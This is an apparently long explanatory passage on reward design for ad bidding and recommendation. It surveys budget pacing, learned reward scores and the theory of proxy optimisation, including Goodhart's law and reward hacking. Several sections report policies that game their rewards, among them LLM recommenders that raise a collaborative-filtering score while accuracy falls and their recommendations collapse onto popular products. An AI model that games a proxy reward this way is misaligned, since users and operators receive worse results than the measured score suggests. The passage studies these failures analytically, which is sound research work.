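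Because the right multipliers depend on future auctions, a multiplier keeps only *expected* spending within the budget, and bidders need a separate check that stops them when the money is gone. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, most of them at Google, describe budgets as hard limits and targets for return on spending as soft ones, where small violations are acceptable. They compare three ways of enforcing both:

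- A joint controller updates both multipliers together. It can overshoot the return target, but by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. With a hundred times as many auctions, the bound on the overshoot is only ten times as high.
- Two separate controllers each propose a bid, and the system uses the lower one. This has a similar guarantee.
- One controller sets a bid for the return target and passes it to another, which lowers it to protect the budget. Here either the violation or the lost value can grow in proportion to the number of auctions.

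The last design is attractive because different teams or companies often run the two controllers, but each controller reacts to results that the other has altered. For example, when the budget controller lowers the bids, the average cost falls, and the other controller may respond by raising the bids again.

Recent methods differ mainly in how they update the multipliers. Chen, Xia and colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, developed a method that uses no reinforcement learning. Every few seconds or minutes, it calculates how much the campaign should spend in the next interval, estimates from recent intervals how spending rises with the bid, and picks the bid that should produce that spending. In simulations it won 24,582 impressions, compared with 24,584 for the best constant bid and 22,754 for a standard method that adjusts λ up or down. It suits video views, which are frequent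 and quickly counted, but not purchases, which are too rare and too delayed.

Reinforcement learning and related methods are meant for such harder cases. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* that competitors and traffic keep changing, so fixed multipliers soon stop being optimal. They also argue that a CPA target does not fully capture what an advertiser wants, since two advertisers with the same target may prefer different ways of bidding.

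In *PRO-Bid*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a Decision Transformer, a model that treats a campaign as a sequence and predicts the next bidding parameter from the value still to be won. The usual version does not track the remaining budget, so they added a count of it. A campaign with a budget of $100 and a target of $10 per conversion starts out needing ten conversions. If it spends $40 on the first two, it has $60 left for the other eight, or $7.50 each, and the model bids more cautiously.

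On AuctionNet, a public benchmark of simulated auctions, PRO-Bid's average cost per conversion was 86% of the target, but it exceeded the target in about 23% of test campaigns. The rival method that won the most conversions, about 2% more than PRO-Bid, exceeded it in 48%. When the cost is too high, the benchmark's main score multiplies a campaign's value by (target ÷ actual cost)², so a 20% overshoot reduces the score by about 31%. The exponent is a choice, much like a weight, and a smaller one would favour more aggressive bidders. In a week-long live test on an e-commerce platform, compliance with the limits rose by 6.18% relative to the existing system, but the paper does not report the actual rate.

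Other researchers put the limits into training as penalties, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *C2*, use the following penalty, where the first factor is 1 if the campaign meets its target:

penalty = (actual CPA ÷ target CPA)² × (share of budget spent)²

The paper describes 1 as the lowest possible penalty, but the formula gives 0.25 for a campaign that meets its target and spends half its budget. A campaign that meets its target and spends its whole budget gets 1, while one that overshoots its target by 20% and spends half gets 0.36. The formula therefore penalizes spending the full budget, although the best solution usually does so. The complete system still scored up to 3.23% higher than the strongest earlier method on AuctionNet, so a good headline result does not rule out a badly shaped penalty.

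A reward may also omit a limit that appears in the problem statement. *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Safin, Khirianova and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the Russian classifieds site Avito, defines a budget and a maximum cost per click. It describes a reward that subtracts penalties for spending and for violations, but its default training reward counts only clicks. An existing controller paces the budget, and the learned policy only adjusts that controller.

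### Pareto and multi-gradient methods

Engineers can also compute the Pareto front and then pick a point on it, instead of fixing weights or limits beforehand. The front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. In the earlier example with C at (6, 6), if mixtures are allowed, the front runs in straight lines from A to C and from C to B. Managers can use the whole front to see how much of one objective they would lose by gaining more of another. Moving from C to A, for instance, gains 4 points of revenue and loses 6 of satisfaction.

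Being on the Pareto front is only weak evidence that a policy is good, since policy A is on it with no satisfaction at all. The front excludes policies that could improve on one objective without losing on another, but it doesn't determine how to trade revenue against satisfaction. With many objectives, few policies are worse than another on every objective, so the front becomes hard to compute and even harder to interpret.

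Multi-gradient methods aim to improve every objective at once. For each objective, they calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect that objective. They combine the gradients into a step that, if small enough, harms none of the objectives. Suppose that raising one parameter increases revenue by 2 but lowers satisfaction by 1, while raising a second increases both by 1. The gradients are (2, 1) for revenue and (−1, 1) for satisfaction. The standard rule uses their shortest weighted average, which is (0, 1), so it raises only the second parameter.

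The method stops when no step would improve both objectives. Where it stops depends on the starting policy, which therefore sets the trade-off between the objectives, as the weights otherwise would. The method also assumes accurate gradients, but in advertising the estimates for rare events such as purchases are noisy, so a step that seems to help both objectives may harm one.

A front can also guide which data a bidder learns from. Wu and colleagues plot each logged campaign by its cost and value, and the campaigns that no other campaign beats form the front. They train the bidder more often on campaigns near this front, long campaigns, and campaigns that met their cost limit. When they sampled all campaigns equally instead, the benchmark score fell from 372 to 363, while the share of campaigns that broke the limit stayed at 23%. Without the running count of remaining money, that share rose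 to 29%. The front therefore helped the bidder win more value, and the count helped it stay within the limit. A further weakness of a front drawn from logs is that some campaigns may be on it only because competition was weak that day.

### Kuaishou's learned score

Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), and its engineers found that combining predictions with hand-set weights was inaccurate and poorly personalized. They replaced the weighted sum with a preference score, or P-Score, which is the output of a neural network. Separate branches of the network learn to predict individual reactions, such as clicking, watching for a long time and liking. A final layer combines what the branches compute with information about the user and the video to produce a single number between 0 and 1, which is used as the reward in reinforcement learning.

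The difficulty is that nobody has recorded a "true" preference for the network to learn. Kuaishou therefore trains p against all the reactions at once, with the loss

loss = −Σ wₖ [yₖ log p + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − p)]

where yₖ is 1 if reaction k happened and 0 if it did not. The hand-set weights have reappeared as wₖ, and the engineers adjust them to tilt the score towards one reaction or another.

Their role is larger than it may seem. If reaction k has probability qₖ for a given user and video, the value of p that minimises the expected loss is

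p = Σ wₖqₖ ÷ Σ wₖ

Suppose a click has weight 1 and probability 0.5, and a like has weight 3 and probability 0.1. The best p is (0.5 + 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.2. A perfectly trained P-Score would therefore be a weighted sum with the same weights for everyone, and it would differ between users only because their probabilities differ. A real network never fits perfectly, and training all the reactions together may well improve the predictions. But the network can't learn from this loss that a like means more from one person than from another.

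The report says that P-Score is more likely than a plain weighted sum to improve all objectives together. Its live test compared OneRec with and without the P-Score reward, so it does not show whether P-Score works better than a hand-weighted reward.

Kuaishou also had to correct the score by hand. Without extra filters, OneRec showed more videos from viral content farms, which clip and repurpose other material. The engineers set a maximum share for these videos and multiplied their P-Score by a factor between 0 and 1 when they exceeded it. Exposure to viral content fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. The maximum share and the factor are two more settings that someone has to choose.

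### Setting the weights for each request

Pinterest kept its ranking formula but trained a policy to choose the weights and the reserve price for each request. Its inputs are the user's profile and past activity, the time and the country. Yang and colleagues limited each weight to ten possible values, but that still left far too many combinations. They therefore sorted the weights into three groups of related actions and raised or lowered the weights in each group together, which left 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 settings.

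To collect training data, Pinterest used randomly chosen settings on at most 0.5% of requests. When it sampled mostly settings close to the existing ones, the policy learned too little about the alternatives. Only one of six combinations of settings, sampling and training method passed both offline checks, which tested whether the policy earned more reward than random choice and whether it avoided giving nearly everyone the same weights.

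The trained policy put more weight on clicks, and less on purchases and revenue, for people who had often clicked in the past. It set a higher reserve price for frequent buyers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as successful personalisation, but someone who clicks out of idle curiosity will also see more advertisements chosen because they attract clicks.

The policy needs a reward, and this is where the weights have gone:

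reward = estimated revenue + α × P(click) + β × P(30-second click) + γ × P(purchase)

People still choose α, β and γ, which are the same for every user but depend on the type of campaign. The values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for pay-per-click campaigns; 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for pay-per-conversion campaigns; and all 0 for pay-per-impression campaigns. The team has fewer numbers to set than before, and these numbers make explicit what the system is meant to maximise.

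This reward is similar to the ranking formula, and a learned policy can help only where the two differ, for example because the reward depends on the campaign type. If there is one advertising slot, α, β and γ are the same for all campaigns, and the reserve price excludes nothing, then using α, β and γ as the ranking weights always picks the advertisement with the highest reward, and no learned policy could do better.

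To make training more stable, Yang and colleagues rescale each probability in the reward so that the lowest value in a training batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This brings back the problem of units, because the number of clicks a purchase is worth then depends on the mix of requests in the batch, even if α, β and γ stay fixed. If the coefficients are equal, click probabilities in a batch run from 1% to 5%, and purchase probabilities run from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a purchase counts as much as a rise of 4 points in the chance of a click. A purchase is then worth 40 clicks. In a batch with the same click probabilities but purchase probabilities from 0.1% to 0.5%, it is worth only 10. The balance between revenue and clicks also shifted when Pinterest changed the coefficients in further live tests.

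## What theory says about optimising a proxy

A reward that combines clicks and purchases is still a proxy, however carefully engineers weigh them. Optimising a proxy can help at first and then do harm, as a small example shows. A publisher divides ten units of effort between headline appeal, h, and content quality, q. The true value to readers is √h + √q, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The proxy reward, based on clicks, is √h alone.

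| Headline effort h | Quality effort q | Proxy √h | True value √h + √q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Between h = 2 and h = 5 the proxy and the true value rise together, but only because the headlines had been neglected. A team that ran several live tests in this range, measuring the true value directly each time, could reasonably conclude that clicks are a good guide. Past h = 5, the loss in quality from each unit moved to headlines outweighs the gain in appeal. By h = 8 the true value is back to its level at h = 2, although the proxy has risen throughout. Early gains therefore show that the starting point had room for improvement, not that the proxy is safe to maximise. If the publisher had started at h = 6, the first step would have lowered the true value.

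### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. All four can arise in advertising and recommendation:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so picking the highest scores also picks errors. A video with the highest predicted satisfaction probably owes its place partly to an overestimate.
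- *Extremal*: optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held, as it does in the headline example.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other. People who are about to buy shoes click on shoe advertisements, yet persuading others to click may sell no more shoes.
- *Adversarial*: someone manipulates the proxy. Metric gaming by creators and fraudsters belongs here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also applies the term to a policy that actively manipulates its own proxy.

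The damage from optimising a proxy depends heavily on the proxy's largest errors. Suppose a reward model scores a million videos correctly on a scale from 0 to 10, except for ten mediocre ones that it scores at 30. The 10,000 highest-scoring videos are nearly all excellent, but the top ten are all mediocre. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than hugely valuable items. Among the highest-scoring items, a higher proxy score then goes with a lower goal value.

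*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. This matters for feeds because a misleading video may be both overrated and bad. The paper calls Goodhart's law strong when the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as selection on the proxy tightens. The headline example fits this definition, since 3.16 is the lowest value that any full division of the ten units can give.

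### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when a reward omits something people value. Their model has four premises:

1. The world has several attributes, and true value rises with each of them.
2. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.
3. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
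4. The system keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest value possible.

If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, as quality does in the headline example. The main theorem shows that true value can also fall below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the feasible outcomes above any given level of value form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction must lead to outcomes that are either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition.

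The model fits an omission better when the possible loss has no set limit, as with damage to an advertiser's reputation. It fits Meta's bidding reward less well, because that reward ignores unspent money and the advertiser can lose no more than the budget they have already accepted.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. A feed with 5 of each has a true value of 20. If the proxy is the sum of only the first two, maximising it gives 7.07 of each and none of the others, for a true value of 14.1. A feed that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7 has a true value of 16, so maximising the proxy makes it worse, although it may improve at first. In their simulation, true value rose and then fell whichever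 pair of attributes the proxy included.

The first and third premises are plausible for a real feed. Attention and screen space are limited, as the second requires, but a better retrieval model can improve both clicks and satisfaction, so the two may start to conflict only after the easy improvements run out. The fourth is doubtful because training stops, the catalogue is finite, and engineers keep changing the reward. The theorem covers any process that keeps raising the proxy, including managers tuning weights by hand. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that people shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

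Adding more measures to the reward does not always solve the problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a proxy assigns a small reward to a step that is useful only as a means. The policy that maximises average proxy reward stays at that step, because reaching the real goal would commit it to a long stretch with little reward. By analogy, an advertising system rewarded for product-page visits as well as purchases might favour people who keep browsing over people who buy and leave.

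One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that a gain in a well-specified proxy is a gain in true value. Guardrail metrics approximate this, but only for attributes the platform measures.

The other is to correct the proxy often, each time rewarding the attributes that yield the most value per unit of resource. At h = 2, a little more headline effort adds value at a rate of 0.35 per unit, against 0.18 for quality, so the publisher should reward headlines. At h = 5 the rates are equal, and it should stop. The guarantee holds only if the system changes things slowly between reviews and sacrifices omitted attributes only where this serves the proxy. The reviewers must also know what people value at the margin, which is hard to measure.

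### When a proxy can rank policies wrongly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question: can raising the proxy *ever* lower the true return? They call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

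A proxy that ranks every item correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose videos A, B and C have true values of 3, 2 and 1, and proxy values of 10, 2 and 1. One policy shows B to every user. Another shows A to 30% of users and C to the rest. The second policy has a higher average proxy value (3.7 against 2) but a lower average true value (1.6 against 2).

The theorem generalises this. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a policy set that contains an *open set*, which roughly means that engineers can slightly adjust the probability of every action in every state independently. Two unhackable rewards must then rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so any difference in relative weights reverses the order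 of some pair of policies. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because both contain open sets.

This warning is weaker than it may seem. In the example, the policy that maximises the proxy always shows A, which is also best for users. The definition also counts reversals of any size, including small ones. For instance, showing A to 90% of users and B to the rest gives a true average of 2.90, while showing A to 94% and C to the rest gives 2.88 but a higher proxy average. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

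Whether the open-set premise holds depends on the system. A feed that serves different videos to different users is a mixture in the sense of the example. But the premise may fail for a neural network, which shares its parameters across situations and so may not be able to adjust its behaviour in each one independently. It may also fail for Meta's bidding rule, which has only a couple of dozen settings. Where the premise fails, we cannot use the theorem to judge whether the proxy is safe to optimise.

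For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy exists, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often they take each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this result without the condition on visit counts, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added. The condition fails, for example, if a platform can only show video A to none, half or all of its users and video B to the rest. Any reward then rises with A's share of users, falls with it or stays constant, so no proxy meets all three requirements. The corrected theorem does not establish that clicks or watch time is such a proxy. In practice, a small policy set is useful because engineers can test each policy.

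The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to models of how an environment responds, such as the simulated users used to train some recommenders. On large policy sets, a model that does not rank policies exactly as reality does will, apart from trivial cases, reverse the order of some pair. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe model. The paper does give a limit on the planning horizon within which reversals larger than a chosen size cannot occur.

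### Users who act against their own preferences

The theorems so far take the true value as given. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a platform that sincerely tries to please its users can misread that value from their behaviour. Their model splits each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and takes system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. It has four quantities:

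- v, the average value of an item to system 2
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more
- p, the "moreishness" of the content, or the probability that system 1 continues regardless

While system 2 is interested, the user gains v − W per item on average. Once it has had enough, the user loses W for each further item that system 1 consumes. Adding the two phases gives

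expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 decides whether to visit at all, so if the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With v = 3 and W = 1, the model gives:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
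| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two changes to a platform can both double session length, even though one doubles the user's utility and the other halves it. An A/B test that measures only session length cannot distinguish between them. If the platform can change only how moreish its content is (how strongly it tempts users to keep consuming), maximising engagement leaves the user with zero utility and on the verge of quitting.

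Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the most useful, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or hold users' interest for longer while giving less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement is nearly optimal. Surveys can help show which case applies, because satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p exceeds q.

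The central premise, that people sometimes consume what they would rather not, is plausible for feeds. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. More crudely, the model also assumes that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth, and that the content does not change during a session or in response to what they do. Because real users differ, a platform would probably lose visitors gradually rather than all at once. The session model fits a single advertisement poorly, although a conversion can also be an impulse purchase that the buyer regrets.

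*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to users who steer an engagement-maximising algorithm by refusing tempting content. If tempting items hold a user for ten minutes and more rewarding ones for four, showing the more rewarding items produces more engagement only when the user accepts the tempting ones less than 40% of the time. The user gives up some enjoyment with each refusal, so only sufficiently patient users succeed. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces the patience required. These results assume that the platform correctly interprets refusals and clicks.

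### Staying where the proxy works

Engineers usually choose a proxy because it tracks value under the current policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for proxies that have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that a base policy encounters. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns a lower true return than the base policy. By this standard, the proxy for videos A, B and C is not hackable, since maximising it gives the best outcome.

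They also prove a lower bound on the change in true return, with σ standing for each reward's standard deviation under the base policy:

true gain ÷ σ(true) ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain ÷ σ(proxy) − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one. Going from half short clips and half long videos to three-quarters clips, with nothing else changed, gives a divergence of 0.25. If r is 0.8 and this change raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations, the true return must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If another policy achieves the same proxy gain with a divergence of 1, the bound is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed. The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything the old one never did. Calculating it requires estimating r, which means measuring the true reward on at least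 a sample.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings, none of them a recommender. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Maximising speed led the automated cars to block motorway on-ramps, and the true return fell from −2,280 to −57,380. When training included a penalty for moving away from the base policy's behaviour, the true return improved to −1,150. Penalising changes in individual action probabilities worked less well in some settings, because small changes at each step can eventually lead to very different situations. For one-step systems such as Pinterest's, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

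Stopping early is another way to limit optimisation. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies on proxies in thousands of small artificial environments. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases, and the effect was milder for policies that gave little weight to later rewards. The rewards were random, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens on real platforms. Their stopping rule provably avoids the fall, but it needs an upper limit on how far the proxy may differ from the true reward.

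*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, maximising a proxy corrected with feedback does no worse than the reference policy. By contrast, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a fixed proxy may need an impractical amount of information to be safe for an extremely capable system. Their lower bound on this information is a measure of how hard safe outcomes are to identify, divided by the highest expected chance of bringing about any particular outcome. If the measure is 10 bits and the chance is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 10 million bits.

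That theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, whereas similar videos usually have similar value. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the bound can remain very large. Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a very uninformative proxy can help if the system optimises it gently enough, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". It guarantees that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but a company would still have to find them.

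## Offline tests of reward functions

Offline tests can measure the loss from a badly chosen reward and identify its cause, which theorems rarely do. The published tests cover bidding, recommendation and writing sales pitches, and the cause of the failure differs between them.

### A bidder that spent its budget too early

*Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is an early example from Alibaba of a reward that looks harmless. The paper describes a bidder trained to win as much value as possible from one day's budget. The day had 96 intervals of 15 minutes, and in each interval the policy could raise or lower its bids by up to about 8%. The value of an impression was its predicted click-through rate. The reward for an interval was the total value of the impressions won in it, and bidding stopped when the budget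 ran out.

Higher bids win more impressions, so they raise the reward for the current interval as long as there is money left. The trained policy bid high from the start of the day and had too little money left for later intervals. As an invented example, suppose an advertiser has $12 and every impression is worth 1 point. Each of three intervals offers six impressions, at $2 each in the first interval and $1 each in the other two.

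| Bid | Won in interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $1.50 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The original return was correct because the undiscounted sum of the interval rewards equals the day's total value, which is what the advertiser wants. The low bid has the higher return, 12 against 6, so a policy that had learned the returns accurately would have chosen it.

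The learning process caused the failure. Wu and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return that will follow each action and the policy usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Early in training, the immediate reward dominates these estimates, so they favor the high bid, 6 to 0. Once the policy routinely bids high, it reaches the later intervals without money and never learns that impressions are cheaper there. Occasional random actions help little, because a low opening bid increases the total return only if the policy also bids sensibly afterwards.

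Wu and colleagues also criticize the reward for ignoring the budget, and Liu, Hu and colleagues repeat the criticism in *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising* (2022). The criticism is true of a single interval's reward but not of the return, which falls if the budget runs out too soon. Meta's production bidder used the same kind of reward successfully, although it only tuned a formula that already paced spending.

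Liu and colleagues add that such a bidder may buy many cheap impressions with low click probabilities, because they add up to more predicted clicks than a few expensive ones. They say the cheap impressions bring advertisers almost no benefit. If so, predicted clicks are the wrong measure of value, and a bidder that learned to maximize them better would make the problem worse.

### Rewarding the best day so far

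The Alibaba team replaced the interval reward with a score for the whole day:

new reward for action a in state s = the highest total value of any day so far in which the policy took action a in state s

In the example, the first low bid now has a reward of 12 and the first high bid a reward of 6, so the better choice is visible immediately. There are too many combinations of state and action to store the new reward for each one, so a second neural network estimates it. The team considered subtracting a charge for spending instead, but expected finding the right charge to take a lot of time.

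The offline test compared both rewards on ten days of logs from January 2018, with 2 billion impressions, using the first seven days for training and the last three for testing. The theoretical optimum was the value that the best constant multiplier would have won, given full knowledge of the day's auctions. The policy with the new reward reached 0.893 of this optimum, while the policy with the interval reward plateaued at 0.418. A plot of one typical case shows the interval-reward policy collecting most of its value early and then running out of money.

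A constant multiplier based on the previous day averaged 0.526 in a separate test on the same data, so reinforcement learning with the interval reward may have been worse than no learning. The paper compares only one trained policy for each reward, but the gap is too wide to easily attribute to luck.

Wu and colleagues also prove that a policy optimal for the new reward is optimal for the original one. Their theorem requires a single starting state and a deterministic process, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. In the proof, they also take for granted that the best possible day is among those already seen.

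Auctions do not meet these conditions, because competitors, budgets and traffic keep changing. In the public logs that Liu and colleagues studied, one advertiser paid 23% more per thousand impressions in the last three days than in the first seven.

When the same action can lead to different results, a reward based on the best day can favour a lucky action over one with a better average. Suppose a cautious opening always leads to a total of 10, while an aggressive one leads to 15 on one day in ten and to 5 on the others. The aggressive opening averages only 6, but its reward is 15 after one lucky day. Actions that the policy tries more often also have more chances of a lucky day. The new reward worked well in Alibaba's test, but the theorem cannot explain that result or guarantee a similar one in another market.

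Later bidders avoid this problem in other ways. Liu and colleagues describe one whose reward is positive when it does better than a fixed bidding rule and negative when it does worse, which explicitly penalizes wasteful spending. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* describes a newer approach at Alibaba, which plans a whole day's spending and scores the plan by the total value it should win. Since bidding stops when the budget is gone, this total already reflects the value lost by spending too early, and no interval is rewarded separately.

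Whole-day scoring removes one learning failure but exposes the bidder to errors in the reward model, which is trained on logs and can be wrong about unusual plans. On real data, the model picked the better of two unfamiliar plans about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The engineers therefore added two limits that keep new plans close to good ones in the logs. Without these limits, some plans spent far too much, others left much of the budget unused, and in some the spending ran backwards. With them, the system raised sales by about 3% over each of four earlier methods in live tests on Taobao.

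### Recommenders trained on another model's scores

Reward-model error is harder to limit in recommendation, where the goal is less clear. In several recent systems, a language model reads a list of products that a person has chosen and generates the next one. The obvious reward is 1 if the person chose that product next and 0 otherwise. Nearly every attempt gets 0, even close guesses, so the reward provides little signal for training.

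A collaborative-filtering model can provide a more detailed reward. It predicts a person's next choice from patterns in many people's histories, and it can score any product, including those the person never chose. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares this reward with three others on Amazon review data. It measures accuracy by the hit rate, the share of test cases in which the person's next choice was among the recommender's top ten products.

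| Reward | Hit rate, industrial products | Hit rate, toys |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, with a penalty for likely-looking wrong answers | 17.07% | 11.25% |
| Exact match only | 17.05% | 10.86% |
| Collaborative-filtering score | 8.89% | 4.37% |
| Similarity of the text to the right answer | 5.87% | 5.56% |

Each of the last two rewards kept rising during training even when accuracy was falling. *MiniOneRec* had reported the same pattern. This is reward hacking if next-choice accuracy is the target.

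The scorer's own limited accuracy explains part of the loss. When a collaborative-filtering model of the same type ranked the products by itself, its hit rate was 10.88% on industrial products and 5.81% on toys. A recommender that copied such a model perfectly would therefore be far less accurate than one trained on exact matches. The recommenders trained on the scorer's ratings were even less accurate than this, so they had found some way to earn high scores other than copying its ranking.

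### Exposure collapse

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for that other way by splitting the score into two parts:

score = the product's average score across users + this user's difference from that average

Suppose a popular shampoo averages 8 points and a beard oil averages 3. For a customer who has bought razors and combs, the model scores the shampoo at 7 and the oil at 6. The full score favours the shampoo, although this customer is less interested in it than the average customer. Subtracting each product's average leaves a personal remainder of −1 for the shampoo and +3 for the oil.

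The researchers took a language model already trained on purchase histories and trained copies of it with different rewards. They measured variety by counting the different products that the recommender ranked first for at least one test user. There were 15,750 test users for beauty products and 19,679 for sports goods. The results below are for the version in which product identifiers are built from descriptions.

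| Reward | Beauty: different top products | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different top products | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Average only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Personal remainder only | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Remainder divided by its usual spread | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |
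| Exact match with a ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |

For beauty, training on the full score cut the number of different products ranked first by more than a third, while the hit rate hardly changed. A team that tracked only the hit rate would have missed this *exposure collapse*. When the reward was the average alone, only 32 different products were ranked first across all 15,750 users.

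Several controls support the conclusion that the average contributes to the collapse. Training with random rewards left 1,313 top products, so further training alone does not narrow the recommendations. A lack of variety in the scoring model does not explain the collapse either, because the model put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked the catalogue directly. Li and colleagues also tested three other types of scoring model, two datasets and two kinds of product identifier, and the number of top products fell in all 16 combinations.

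The reason a varied scorer produces a narrow recommender is less certain. A likely explanation is that a product with a high average score earns a good reward for almost any user, so training can raise its probability for all users. Learning which products suit which user histories takes more examples, and the recommender receives scores for only 16 candidates at a time.

The correction, called centring, subtracts each product's average score from its reward during training. The researchers calculate these averages before training by scoring the whole catalogue for 4,000 sampled purchase histories. Using 500 or 16,000 histories instead gave almost the same result.

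Centring can lower the hit rate because the average it removes contains real information. The customer with the razors may still be more likely to buy the popular shampoo than the beard oil. On beauty products, centring lowered the hit rate from 8.43% to 8.13%, so about 47 fewer users had their next choice in the top ten. The difference was statistically significant in all three repetitions. On sports goods, centring gave a slightly higher hit rate than the full score, but still a lower one than the starting model.

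The overall hit rate also hides gains and losses for particular groups of users. Among users whose next choice was a moderately popular sports product, training on the full score cut the hit rate from 1.23% to 0.54%, and centring brought it back up to 1.14%. On beauty products, centring lowered the hit rate for users whose next choice was very popular.

A milder correction may work better. Subtracting only half of the average left 1,349 top beauty products with a hit rate of 8.50%, almost exactly where the model had started. A simple penalty on popular products did about equally well. Making the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times stronger, a remedy similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues tested, left only 847 products. Such penalties limit how far a policy moves but do not change which direction earns the most reward.

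In the table, exact match has the best hit rate on both datasets and more variety than the starting model on beauty products, so a company would need a reason to use even a corrected collaborative-filtering score instead. However, with a different kind of product identifier, the corrected rewards did slightly better than exact match on sports goods.

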